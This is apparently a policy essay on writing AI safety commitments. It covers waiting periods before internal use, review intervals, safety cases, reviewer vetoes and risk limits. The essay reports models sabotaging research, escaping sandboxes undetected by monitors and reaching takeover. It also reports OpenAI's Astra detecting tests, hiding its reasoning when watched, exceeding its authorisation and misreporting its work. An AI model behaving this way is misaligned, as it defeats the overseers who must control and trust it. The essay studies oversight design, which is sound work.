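|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait before a use | "No new model will work on its successor until 60 days after its training ends." | An untested model corrupts or speeds up the research behind the next one |
| Minimum gap between generations | "Halden will start training at most one new flagship model every 180 days." | Capabilities grow faster than safety work can keep up |
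| Maximum interval between assessments | "Halden will complete a full risk assessment at least every 90 days." | The last assessment no longer describes the models in use |
| Advance notice of release | "Halden will give the government access 30 days before it offers a model to the public." | Outsiders have no time to prepare for misuse |

A minimum wait before internal use addresses the risk that a model will sabotage its developer's research. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how a model that works on its developer's experiments could alter figures, hide inconvenient results or lead researchers towards useless ideas. If Halden gives a model this work on the day its training ends, a model that nobody has properly tested may influence its successor.

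A minimum gap between generations limits the pace directly, whether people or models do the research. If Halden needs 120 days to produce each generation, a 90-day gap changes nothing. If AI help cuts the 120 days to 14, the same gap holds Halden to at most one generation every 90 days. Halden could respond by making each generation a bigger step, so a gap also needs a limit on the size of the step.

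In 2023, the Future of Life Institute requested a single, fixed pause of six months. In an interview that year for Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Jonas Schuett, lead author of *From Principles to Rules*, proposed instead that developers pause only when a model fails specific tests. Under his proposal, there might be many pauses, and their length would not be arbitrary.

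Advance notice of a release protects people outside the company. In May 2026 the White House was weighing an order that would give officials early access to new models, though their review would not necessarily block a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Even without a veto, though, notice can give software companies time to repair flaws that the model might exploit. Notice does not slow development inside the AI company. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that longer holds before public release could help American companies keep their lead, since Chinese developers learn a lot from the models Americans release.

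### Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a minimum wait of 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time, the company will not use the model in any research meant to make later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full wording. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches). Anthropic's engineers can therefore use a new model on its first day to search the company's software for security holes, but they must wait until day 15 to use it for research on training its successor, and can use the previous model for that research until then.

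Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step. For the law, he proposed a longer wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially. He mentioned no power to shorten it. The legal wait would cover frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic's own rule has no such qualifier, so it may cover smaller advances too.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) treats the difference between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with one another and satisfy investors. Amodei defends the shorter wait by arguing that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which operators lower into a nuclear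 reactor to slow the chain reaction.

The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the inadequacy of the offer nearly left him speechless. He assumed that Anthropic could no longer stop AI after six more generations of Claude, and that no progress would happen during the waits. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days. Häggström considered even this generous, because six generations may be far too high an estimate. He also objected that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do the same. He argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally, and that Anthropic could also abandon the project.

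Amodei rejects that last option. He believes that stopping is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Häggström's calculation is a good argument against the claim that 14 days would postpone dangerous AI. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a company should examine a model before using it to help develop the next one, because what testers can learn in two weeks then matters more than the total delay.

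### How much a wait can slow development

Suppose a developer produces a new generation every T days and then adopts a wait of w days. If all capabilities research stopped during the wait, each generation would take T + w days, so the interval between generations would grow by a factor of

(T + w) / T

A 14-day wait lengthens a 120-day development cycle by 12%, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 75%. If AI help shortens the cycle to 14 days, the same waits make it 2 and 7.4 times as long. A fixed wait therefore causes a proportionally larger delay as development speeds up, without anyone having to notice the acceleration or revise the rule.

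A waiting period can multiply the total time and still add few days. Over six generations, a 14-day wait per generation adds at most 84 days, whether each generation takes 120 days or 14. The total rises from 720 days to 804 in the slow case and from 84 to 168 in the fast case. Häggström is therefore right that the waits add no more calendar time when the loop is faster, although in the fast case they make up half of all the time anyone has to react.

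Anthropic's recent pace falls between these. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. If those 48 days separated two generations, a 14-day wait would add at most 29% to the interval and a 90-day wait at most 188%. But the releases belong to different product lines, and the time between real advances may be longer.

The formula gives an upper bound because research continues during the wait. People can still use the previous model, and a training run that engineers have already designed can continue. If the developer would have spent ten days testing the new model before using it anyway, a 14-day wait adds only four days.

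Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period by simulating how AI progress might accelerate once AI does much of the research. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. With Häggström's six generations, the upper bounds would be 84 and 360 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the simulated delays are shorter because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September.

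A simpler calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a generation takes 120 days of work with the newest model, and that researchers work at 80% of that speed with the previous model, 64% with the one before that, and so on. During a 90-day wait, they use the previous model and complete 72 days' worth of work. They then do the remaining 48 days' worth with the new model, so the generation takes 138 days. That is 15% longer than it would take without the wait, well below the 75% bound.

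When generations come faster, the rule leaves researchers using models that are many generations old. At one generation every 14 days, a 90-day wait would at first leave them with a model six or seven generations old. This would slow their work, so new models would arrive less often and researchers would be fewer generations behind. In this example, the time between generations settles at about 28 days, with researchers using models three or four generations old.

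The table shows how many times longer each generation would take under different waits.

| Wait | 120-day cycle, upper bound | 120-day cycle, using older models | 14-day cycle, upper bound | 14-day cycle, using older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 90 days | 1.75 | 1.15 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 270 days | 3.25 | 1.4 | 20 | 3.5 |

The 80% figure is invented, and nobody has published a good measurement of how much research slows down when researchers use a previous-generation model. The wait would still matter more when generations come faster, whatever the percentage.

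The effect of such a rule is also limited today. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and thought that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the gain. On the central figures, Anthropic would work at about 60% of its present speed without AI, so even a complete ban on AI in its research would make each generation take only about two thirds longer. This limit will rise if models take over more of the work.

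### The nine-month rule

A few months before Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed a rule that works the same way but lasts nine months. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research, and the government would impose the rule on every American frontier company. If it had applied on 1 December 2026, Anthropic's researchers would have been limited to models trained by 1 March. They would almost certainly have lost Opus 5.5, which customers had been using since September.

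The group's main reason for the rule is that it delays when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own goals. The public would also probably have a model before the developer's researchers could use it, which would help society respond. The rule has its largest effect if AI research accelerates sharply, so people who doubt this acceleration have less reason to oppose the rule.

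AI Futures Project used its own simulation to compare the nine-month rule with one that reserves most of a company's computing power for customers and published safety research. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress at lower levels of capability and slowed it more at higher levels. This fits the table, where even a 270-day wait has a modest effect on a slow cycle. The result depends on the group's assumptions about how AI research speeds up. Its members disagree about the timing, with median dates for the full automation of software engineering ranging from 2027 to 2030, and they describe all their proposals as tentative.

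In the long run, AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk itself, which outside assessors would estimate for each company. A rule based on a model's age slows down a safe system as much as a dangerous one, while a risk limit would reward a developer for choosing safer methods. But the group accepts that a government could abuse a risk limit more easily, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

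Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's proposal but would not let a developer use a model to build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would probably find faults that a small team would miss. The drawback is that a developer with a model too dangerous to sell would have to release it or give up using it for research. Anthropic paused general releases in November because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and Patel's rule would have given it a reason to end that pause early.

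How much a wait hurts a company's position also depends on whether its rivals wait too. In the simulation, a 14-day wait sets a company back about a month, which it can accept on its own if it is a few months ahead. A 60-day wait sets it back about four months, which could be its whole lead. This is a better reason to propose the longer wait as a law than to think 14 days is enough.

A national law raises the same difficulty with foreign rivals. AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped, so a 126-day delay would use up about a third of that lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's proposals as a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he thinks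 a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement.

### Where judgement comes back in

Anthropic's rule leaves room for argument about when training ended, whether the model advances the frontier, and which work counts as safety research. Once somebody has decided those questions, the 14 days are easy to count.

Developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training ends. Suppose Halden finishes training on 1 March, finds a fault and retrains the model slightly on 12 March. If the two-week wait began on 1 March, Halden can use the new version on 15 March, when testers have had it for only three days. If every change restarts the wait, each repair starts another two-week delay, which gives Halden a reason to leave faults unfixed. Under Anthropic's wording, the wait also begins "after training", so read literally it does not cover a half-trained version that researchers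 start using early.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids much of this by attaching the clock to each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model made during or after training. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact parameters, with an auditor. It may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period has passed, although it may continue training it. The proposal does not block further training, partly because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testers to examine. In an emergency the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would have to confirm or revoke the decision.

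Whether a model "advances the frontier" depends on whether Anthropic means the best model anywhere or the developer's own best model. Under the first reading, a company in second place could build a much better model than its last one without having to wait. The second gives every developer a baseline. The word "significantly" in the proposed law also reopens a loophole, because a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. To close it, annawang compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and a minimum level of capability would exempt harmless models.

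The exemption for safety work is the hardest to define. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate the two because the company knows so much more than the regulator does. For example, Halden might ask a new model to write a thousand difficult programming tasks to test whether it cheats. Halden's engineers could then use the same tasks to train the model's successor to program better. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work.

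One answer is to exempt less. AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. It also suggests letting developers use new models for safety research only with computing power reserved for work they publish. A company that did capabilities research there would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. A simpler rule would allow only tests of the new model itself, at the price of delaying its help with other safety problems. Halden could write this as follows:

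> Halden will not use any version of a covered model, except to test that model, until 60 days after filing a fingerprint of that version with its outside auditor. A model is covered if, on any test in the annex, it scores at least five points higher than the last model to complete its wait. If Halden changes a version only to repair a fault that testers have found, the wait for the new version is 14 days.

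Someone still has to choose the tests in the annex and decide whether a change is only a repair. But they can choose the tests before the model exists, when they do not yet know which tests would suit the company.

### What testers can do in 14, 60 or 90 days

A short waiting period is long enough for tests that can run in parallel. Testers need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. With enough chips, they could do this in a few days. Two weeks should also be enough for the standard automated tests and for a first attempt by experts to break the safeguards.

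Testing takes longer when its steps have to happen in sequence. If testers follow a model through a ten-day project and then study the records for five days, one round takes 15 days, which is longer than a 14-day wait. A 60-day wait has room for four rounds and a 90-day wait for six, so Halden could fix a fault and check whether the repair had worked. annawang suggests starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90, because more capable models develop problems that are harder to find quickly. These include faults that appear only in long tasks, in models that keep memories, or in swarms of models.

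The few assessments with known durations also support the longer periods. Anthropic's old policy set a target of about a month for a comprehensive assessment. That would not fit into a 14-day wait, but a 60-day wait would leave about a month to act on the results. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings a week later, 85 days after it started. A 90-day wait would have left five days to respond. The comparison is rough, because METR was measuring the pace of the company's progress, not clearing one model for use.

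Companies have sometimes chosen to wait longer than any of these periods. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back the release of Mythos from February to June 2026, though the delay did not apply to using the model for research.

More time does not help if the tests cannot settle the question. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes OpenAI's model Astra, which was tested after the company had paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Another month of testing might have produced more results of the same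 kind, and a fixed waiting period would have ended without showing whether Astra was safe.

The drafter can choose a period by listing the tests the company must run, adding up the time for those that can't run in parallel, and allowing time for one repair and a retest. By that measure, 14 days is enough to catch an obvious fault in a new model. Of the three periods, 60 days is the shortest that allows a month-long assessment and a serious response to it. A developer can gain some time by testing checkpoints before training ends, provided the finished model does not differ much from them.

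### Setting a review interval

A review interval has to be short enough that the last assessment still describes the models in use. A model can become more dangerous without a new training run if engineers give it better tools or let it work longer on each task. Anthropic used a six-month interval until February 2026, and its risk reports now come out every three to six months.

The drafter can start by deciding how much progress may go unexamined. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, which means threefold in six months and 1.7-fold in three. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows ninefold in six months and threefold in three. A fixed review interval therefore protects less as development accelerates, while a fixed waiting period becomes more restrictive. To keep the same protection after such a doubling, Halden would have to halve the review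 interval. It could promise in advance to do so whenever measured progress reached a stated rate.

How long each assessment takes also matters. Suppose Halden starts an assessment every 180 days and publishes the findings 85 days later, as METR did. Just before each new report appears, the latest published findings describe the models as they were 265 days earlier. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute grows almost fivefold in that time. The clause should therefore limit the age of the evidence as well as the time between reports. Anthropic, for example, requires a risk report to describe its models as they stood within the previous 30 days.

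Assessments can also come too often, as Anthropic found with its three-month cycle. Halden could keep a six-month interval for the full assessment and repeat a short set of automated tests every month. If the scores rose by more than a stated amount, it would do the full assessment early.

A missed deadline needs a consequence too. When Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late in 2024, nothing in the published record suggests that it had to stop using any model while they were overdue. Halden could promise not to use its newest model for further capabilities research while an assessment is overdue. A delay would then hurt the company from the first day, so its managers would have a reason to start on time.

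## Writing a discretionary review

A waiting period gives testers time to examine a model, but somebody still has to decide from their results whether the model may go ahead. If a commitment leaves that decision to "our safety board" without further detail, the developer keeps almost complete freedom. A drafter can limit that freedom by specifying what evidence the reviewers see, who they are, which of them can block a model, how sure they must be and what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had put much of this in writing by late 2026. Anthropic assesses the risk from its models together every three to six months, while OpenAI reviews each model as it moves from research to wider use and has begun to review individual training runs.

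### What the reviewers see

Anthropic's decision-makers work from a risk report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff must identify how its models might contribute to a catastrophe, present the test results and describe the safeguards. They estimate the risk that remains despite them and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic began using a powerful model internally between two reports, the next report must cover how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

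OpenAI is moving towards safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the method comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued early on for applying it to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Besides reporting test results, a developer has to show how they support the conclusion, so that a reviewer can look for weak steps in the argument.

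OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Altman had been less guarded earlier that month. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that OpenAI already prepared safety cases before runs that it expected to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully. He also said that older policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had focused on deploying finished models.

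According to 卜's detailed summary of the new guidelines on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a safety case must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors what it does. Suppose Halden's training team argues that its model has a 10% chance of trying to break out during a run, that the sandbox (an isolated computer environment) stops 95% of attempts, and that monitors catch 90% of the rest. The chance of an undetected escape is then 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

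That multiplication assumes the monitors work just as well after the sandbox has failed. If the flaw that lets a model out often hides it from the monitors too, they might miss half of the escapes, and the chance of an undetected escape would rise to 0.25%, or 1 in 400. A reviewer can find this mistake only by seeing the argument behind the final figure.

OpenAI also requires a colleague outside the training team to look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent report. The training team must then respond. This is probably the easiest of OpenAI's guidelines for another developer to copy, and it provides a check on the people who write the safety case, who usually want the run to go ahead. A drafter should also specify who chooses the dissenter, because the training team could otherwise pick a friend.

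### Who decides and who can block

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide what the company may do based on it. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models. This exception is well chosen, because a company racing its competitors can use that argument to justify almost anything.

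OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and to a safety committee of the board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI stated that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal deployment and another before it reaches customers, but wrote only that the advisory group "may" review these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers internal deployment only where a model might circumvent oversight.

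The rule for training runs is stricter. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto a run. If a run has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing it, the chance of stopping the run is about 22% when a majority must object and 66% when one veto is enough. But individual vetoes also block more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, a majority rule would block about 3% of safe runs, and individual vetoes would block 27%.

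A veto helps less if all the reviewers tend to overlook the same things, as executives with the same launch date in mind may do. OpenAI tries to counter this by making the senior leader of a run answerable for its safety case and by counting safety work in performance reviews. Neither company's rules let anyone outside it stop a model. Amodei's proposed law would give regulators that power. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A voluntary commitment can come closest to this by giving one of the vetoes to an outsider. An outside veto matters most when the developer is in a great hurry, since the delegation model suggests that the developer's own judgement is then worth little.

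### How sure the reviewers must be

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided under its Preparedness Framework that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it acted without waiting for proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI tightened these controls because it was unsure how capable Astra was, but it later released the model even though its testers, unsure how it would behave, had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

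A commitment can settle in advance what happens when reviewers are in doubt. If Halden writes that it will release a model unless reviewers find it dangerous, an inconclusive test lets the release go ahead. If it writes that it will release a model only if reviewers find it safe enough, the same test blocks the release. The second wording is safer, but it needs to explain what "safe enough" means. Otherwise, overly cautious reviewers could reject every model, while hurried ones could approve them all.

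Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" against catastrophe. For example, once AI systems can automate top-level research, a developer should argue strongly that nobody could use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. But Anthropic promises to delay its own work in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

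In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it must make the strong argument before going ahead, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make the argument, and it must match their precautions. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, or if Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, as it admits it often won't. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision entirely to its own judgement.

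Reviewers also need to relate the evidence to how much people will use the model. If Halden's testers run 3,000 tasks and see no serious failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for a model that does ten such tasks a day, but if engineers give it 10,000 a day, it could seriously fail about ten times a day.

### What the company publishes

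Anthropic redacts parts of its published risk reports. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it gives the full text to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled people. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a public reader could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its officer, chief executive, board or trust can each decide that the redactions are extensive enough, and the trust can also request an outside review at any time.

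The terms for these reviewers are quite good. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties there, and the trust must approve them. They see an almost complete report and can publish criticism of it, or of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential details. The main weakness is that their review comes late. The chief executive and the officer have usually approved the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of that handover. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may have been acting on the report for weeks before a serious objection appears. The company hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board's.

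OpenAI gives its safety cases to the board's safety committee and gives auditors enough access to check them. It promises to publish its findings after investigating a serious case of misalignment. An outsider could therefore learn much more about a safety case that failed than about one OpenAI is relying on now.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed that the law require regular risk reports and independent evaluators. thezvi values the existing reports, which have often disclosed things that embarrassed the developers, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. His objection is strongest for a company that publishes only because the law requires it. Publishing the dissent too would make gaming somewhat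 harder, since the company would have to find an internal critic willing to write an empty criticism.

Halden could combine the better parts of both systems:

> Halden will not start a frontier reinforcement learning run unless three reviewers, one of them from outside the company, each approve its safety case. The head of safety will choose a colleague outside the training team to write a dissent. The reviewers will have both documents for at least 14 days. Each will record a separate estimate of the risk and name a finding that would reverse the decision. Within 30 days of the decision, Halden will publish the estimates, the reasons, the dissent and a list of anything it has removed.

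Outsiders can later check whether the named finding has occurred. If a reviewer writes that one escape from the sandbox would change her mind, and a model then escapes, Halden cannot easily claim that nothing important has changed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers have sometimes used their judgement to hold back a release when no numerical trigger required it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the launch. In The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise* reports that it could continue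 without asking permission and use outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

Counting operations would not have revealed this fault, because it lay in how the model behaved. OpenAI could have set a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in advance, but it would have had to choose that rate before knowing how much useful persistence the model would lose by meeting it. Someone who has seen the results for both can make that trade-off better.

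At the time, an outsider could tell that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned launch shortly before its developer conference, and could name the faults that led to the decision. But in her published remarks, Jain put no figure on the "extremely high bar" she described for models that the company ships to users, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the model had missed it. They also couldn't tell how much of the decision was about safety, because an agent that misreports its own work is also a poor product. And because the bar she described was for models shipped to users, the cancellation didn't show that OpenAI had stopped using the model internally.

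OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and planned to find the cause of the problem and train the right behaviour with reinforcement learning. It had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The decision therefore delayed OpenAI by roughly two months between versions. Because OpenAI had not published a pass mark, outsiders could not check whether the new models met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed.

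### Anthropic's delays and OpenAI's reply

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. He said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision. Reuters reports that the company would extend the delay if its safety and security work was not good enough by January. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic had raised the standards it required before training. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security problems and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

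Outsiders had no way to confirm the original start date, since a company can plan a training run without telling anyone. They also couldn't tell how long Anthropic would have needed anyway to prepare its new clusters. The announcement is still decent evidence. Amodei described the setbacks to internal and commercial launches as "costly delays" 11 days after the company's stock market debut, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors about its plans. But Anthropic did not publish the standard its work must reach by January, so if pre-training starts on time, outsiders will not know whether the company met its standard or lowered it.

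The pause on general releases was even harder to observe. Anthropic had released new models three weeks before the announcement, after a gap of 48 days, so three weeks without another would have looked normal. A company that pauses should publish its condition for resuming on the day it announces the pause, so that others can hold it to that condition.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports their complaint that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Their example was OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which they said had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Unlike Anthropic's delay, the pause was a response to an incident, as an agent had just got through a gap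 in OpenAI's network restrictions.

Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word. Each threshold would in effect require the same kind of safety case from every developer, so careful companies would no longer have to guess whether their rivals were taking the same care.

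The proposal leaves out most of what a drafter would need. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki had also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That statement commits OpenAI to very little until the company specifies what evidence would show that control was at risk.

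### A disputed decision to release

Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example of a contested judgement. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic released it with ASL-3 safeguards and announced that it had "ruled out" any need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

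Obsolete complained about this release because the warning-sign tests for that level were missing. Anthropic replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds, which answers the charge that it had no standard. A reviewer can compare a model with a general description of a dangerous capability and honestly conclude that the model falls short of it.

But readers who knew the threshold still could not check the verdict against tests that Anthropic had chosen before it saw the results. They could infer that Anthropic took the biological risk seriously enough to strengthen its safeguards, but they had to trust its judgement about the higher level. Obsolete's account does not show that the verdict was wrong. Anthropic could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing the tests and pass marks in advance, even if it later had to explain why it had replaced a test with a better one.

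### Limiting risk or limiting compute

A law or an agreement between developers could rely much more on judgement by limiting the risk each company creates. AI Futures Project compares such a risk limit with limits on how companies use their computing power. Under its main compute rule, a company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% to improve its models. Under the risk limit, several assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum for the weighted average of their estimates.

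Unlike a compute rule, a risk limit rewards safety work. Suppose Halden finds a method that makes a model's reasoning easy to monitor but needs ten times as much computing power. Under the compute rule, Halden has the same 5% as its rivals but gets much less from it, so the safer method puts it at a disadvantage. Under a risk limit, the method lowers Halden's estimated risk and may allow it to continue when a rival has to stop. A risk limit would also give a company that catches a model trying to corrupt its successor a strong reason to withdraw that model, whereas a compute rule would let the company continue at the same slow pace.

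Fixed shares of computing power slow development mostly while models are still fairly weak, whereas a risk limit slows it most when the danger is greatest. That is also when capable AI could help most with safety research.

Compute rules are cruder but much easier to enforce evenly. Auditors can check whether a company used 70% of its computing power for customers, and the same percentage applies to every company. A company could still bribe an official to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare the company's records with the rule. If an assessor put a favoured company's risk at 0.8% and a disfavoured one's at 1.2%, investigators would have no such record to show whether the assessor was fair.

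AI Futures Project gives an example of how a monthly risk limit might be calculated. It supposes that the dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed, starting with AI that fully automates coding and ending with AI that dominates top human experts at nearly every mental task. At that speed, it supposes a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Risk-based regulation might reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group calculates that, with three frontier companies, each could create an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

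The figures are consistent if the risks are independent and the period still lasts 18 months. Over 54 company-months, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%, so the chance of a takeover is 42%. At full speed, the same calculation gives about 2.5% per company per month. But regulation is supposed to make the period longer. If it added a year, three companies at 1% a month would face a 60% chance of takeover over the 30 months, and the limit would have to fall to just under 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. A drafter should therefore limit the total risk over the whole period as well as the monthly rate.

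Even 1% is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread over a month is almost 14,000 times that per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. AI Futures Project accepts the comparison and warns that even a 1% limit might be extremely hard to meet.

The bigger problem for a commitment is that nobody could show that an estimate of 1% was wrong. A company whose true risk is 1% a month has an 83% chance of going 18 months without a takeover. At 2% a month, the chance is still 70%, so the public would learn almost nothing from 18 quiet months about which figure was right. Three companies would have to go more than eight years without a takeover before the evidence favoured 1% over 2% by 20 to one, and a takeover would come too late to correct the estimate. Assessors might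 not even agree on when a takeover had happened. One might count the day a chief executive could no longer switch off the company's own data centre, while another might wait until a government could no longer shut the company down.

This makes the assessors easy to pressure. Suppose three of them estimate Halden's risk at 0.5%, 0.8% and 2%. The average is 1.1%, so the company must stop. If Halden persuades the most worried assessor to lower her figure to 1.6%, the average drops to 0.97% and work can continue. She could defend either figure in good faith. AI Futures Project recognises this danger and would start with simpler rules, moving to a risk limit only as institutions improve. That order makes sense, particularly since the outside risk assessment it cites from METR gives no numerical estimate.

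Assessors could build a track record by forecasting how often smaller, more common incidents will happen, such as attempts to escape a sandbox or actions a user had not authorised. If an assessor repeatedly predicted two incidents a quarter and the company logged ten, a regulator would have good reason to give her estimates less weight. Even a good record would be weak evidence that an assessor can forecast the rarest and worst outcomes, because someone who predicts small escapes well may be wrong about how often one would lead to a takeover.

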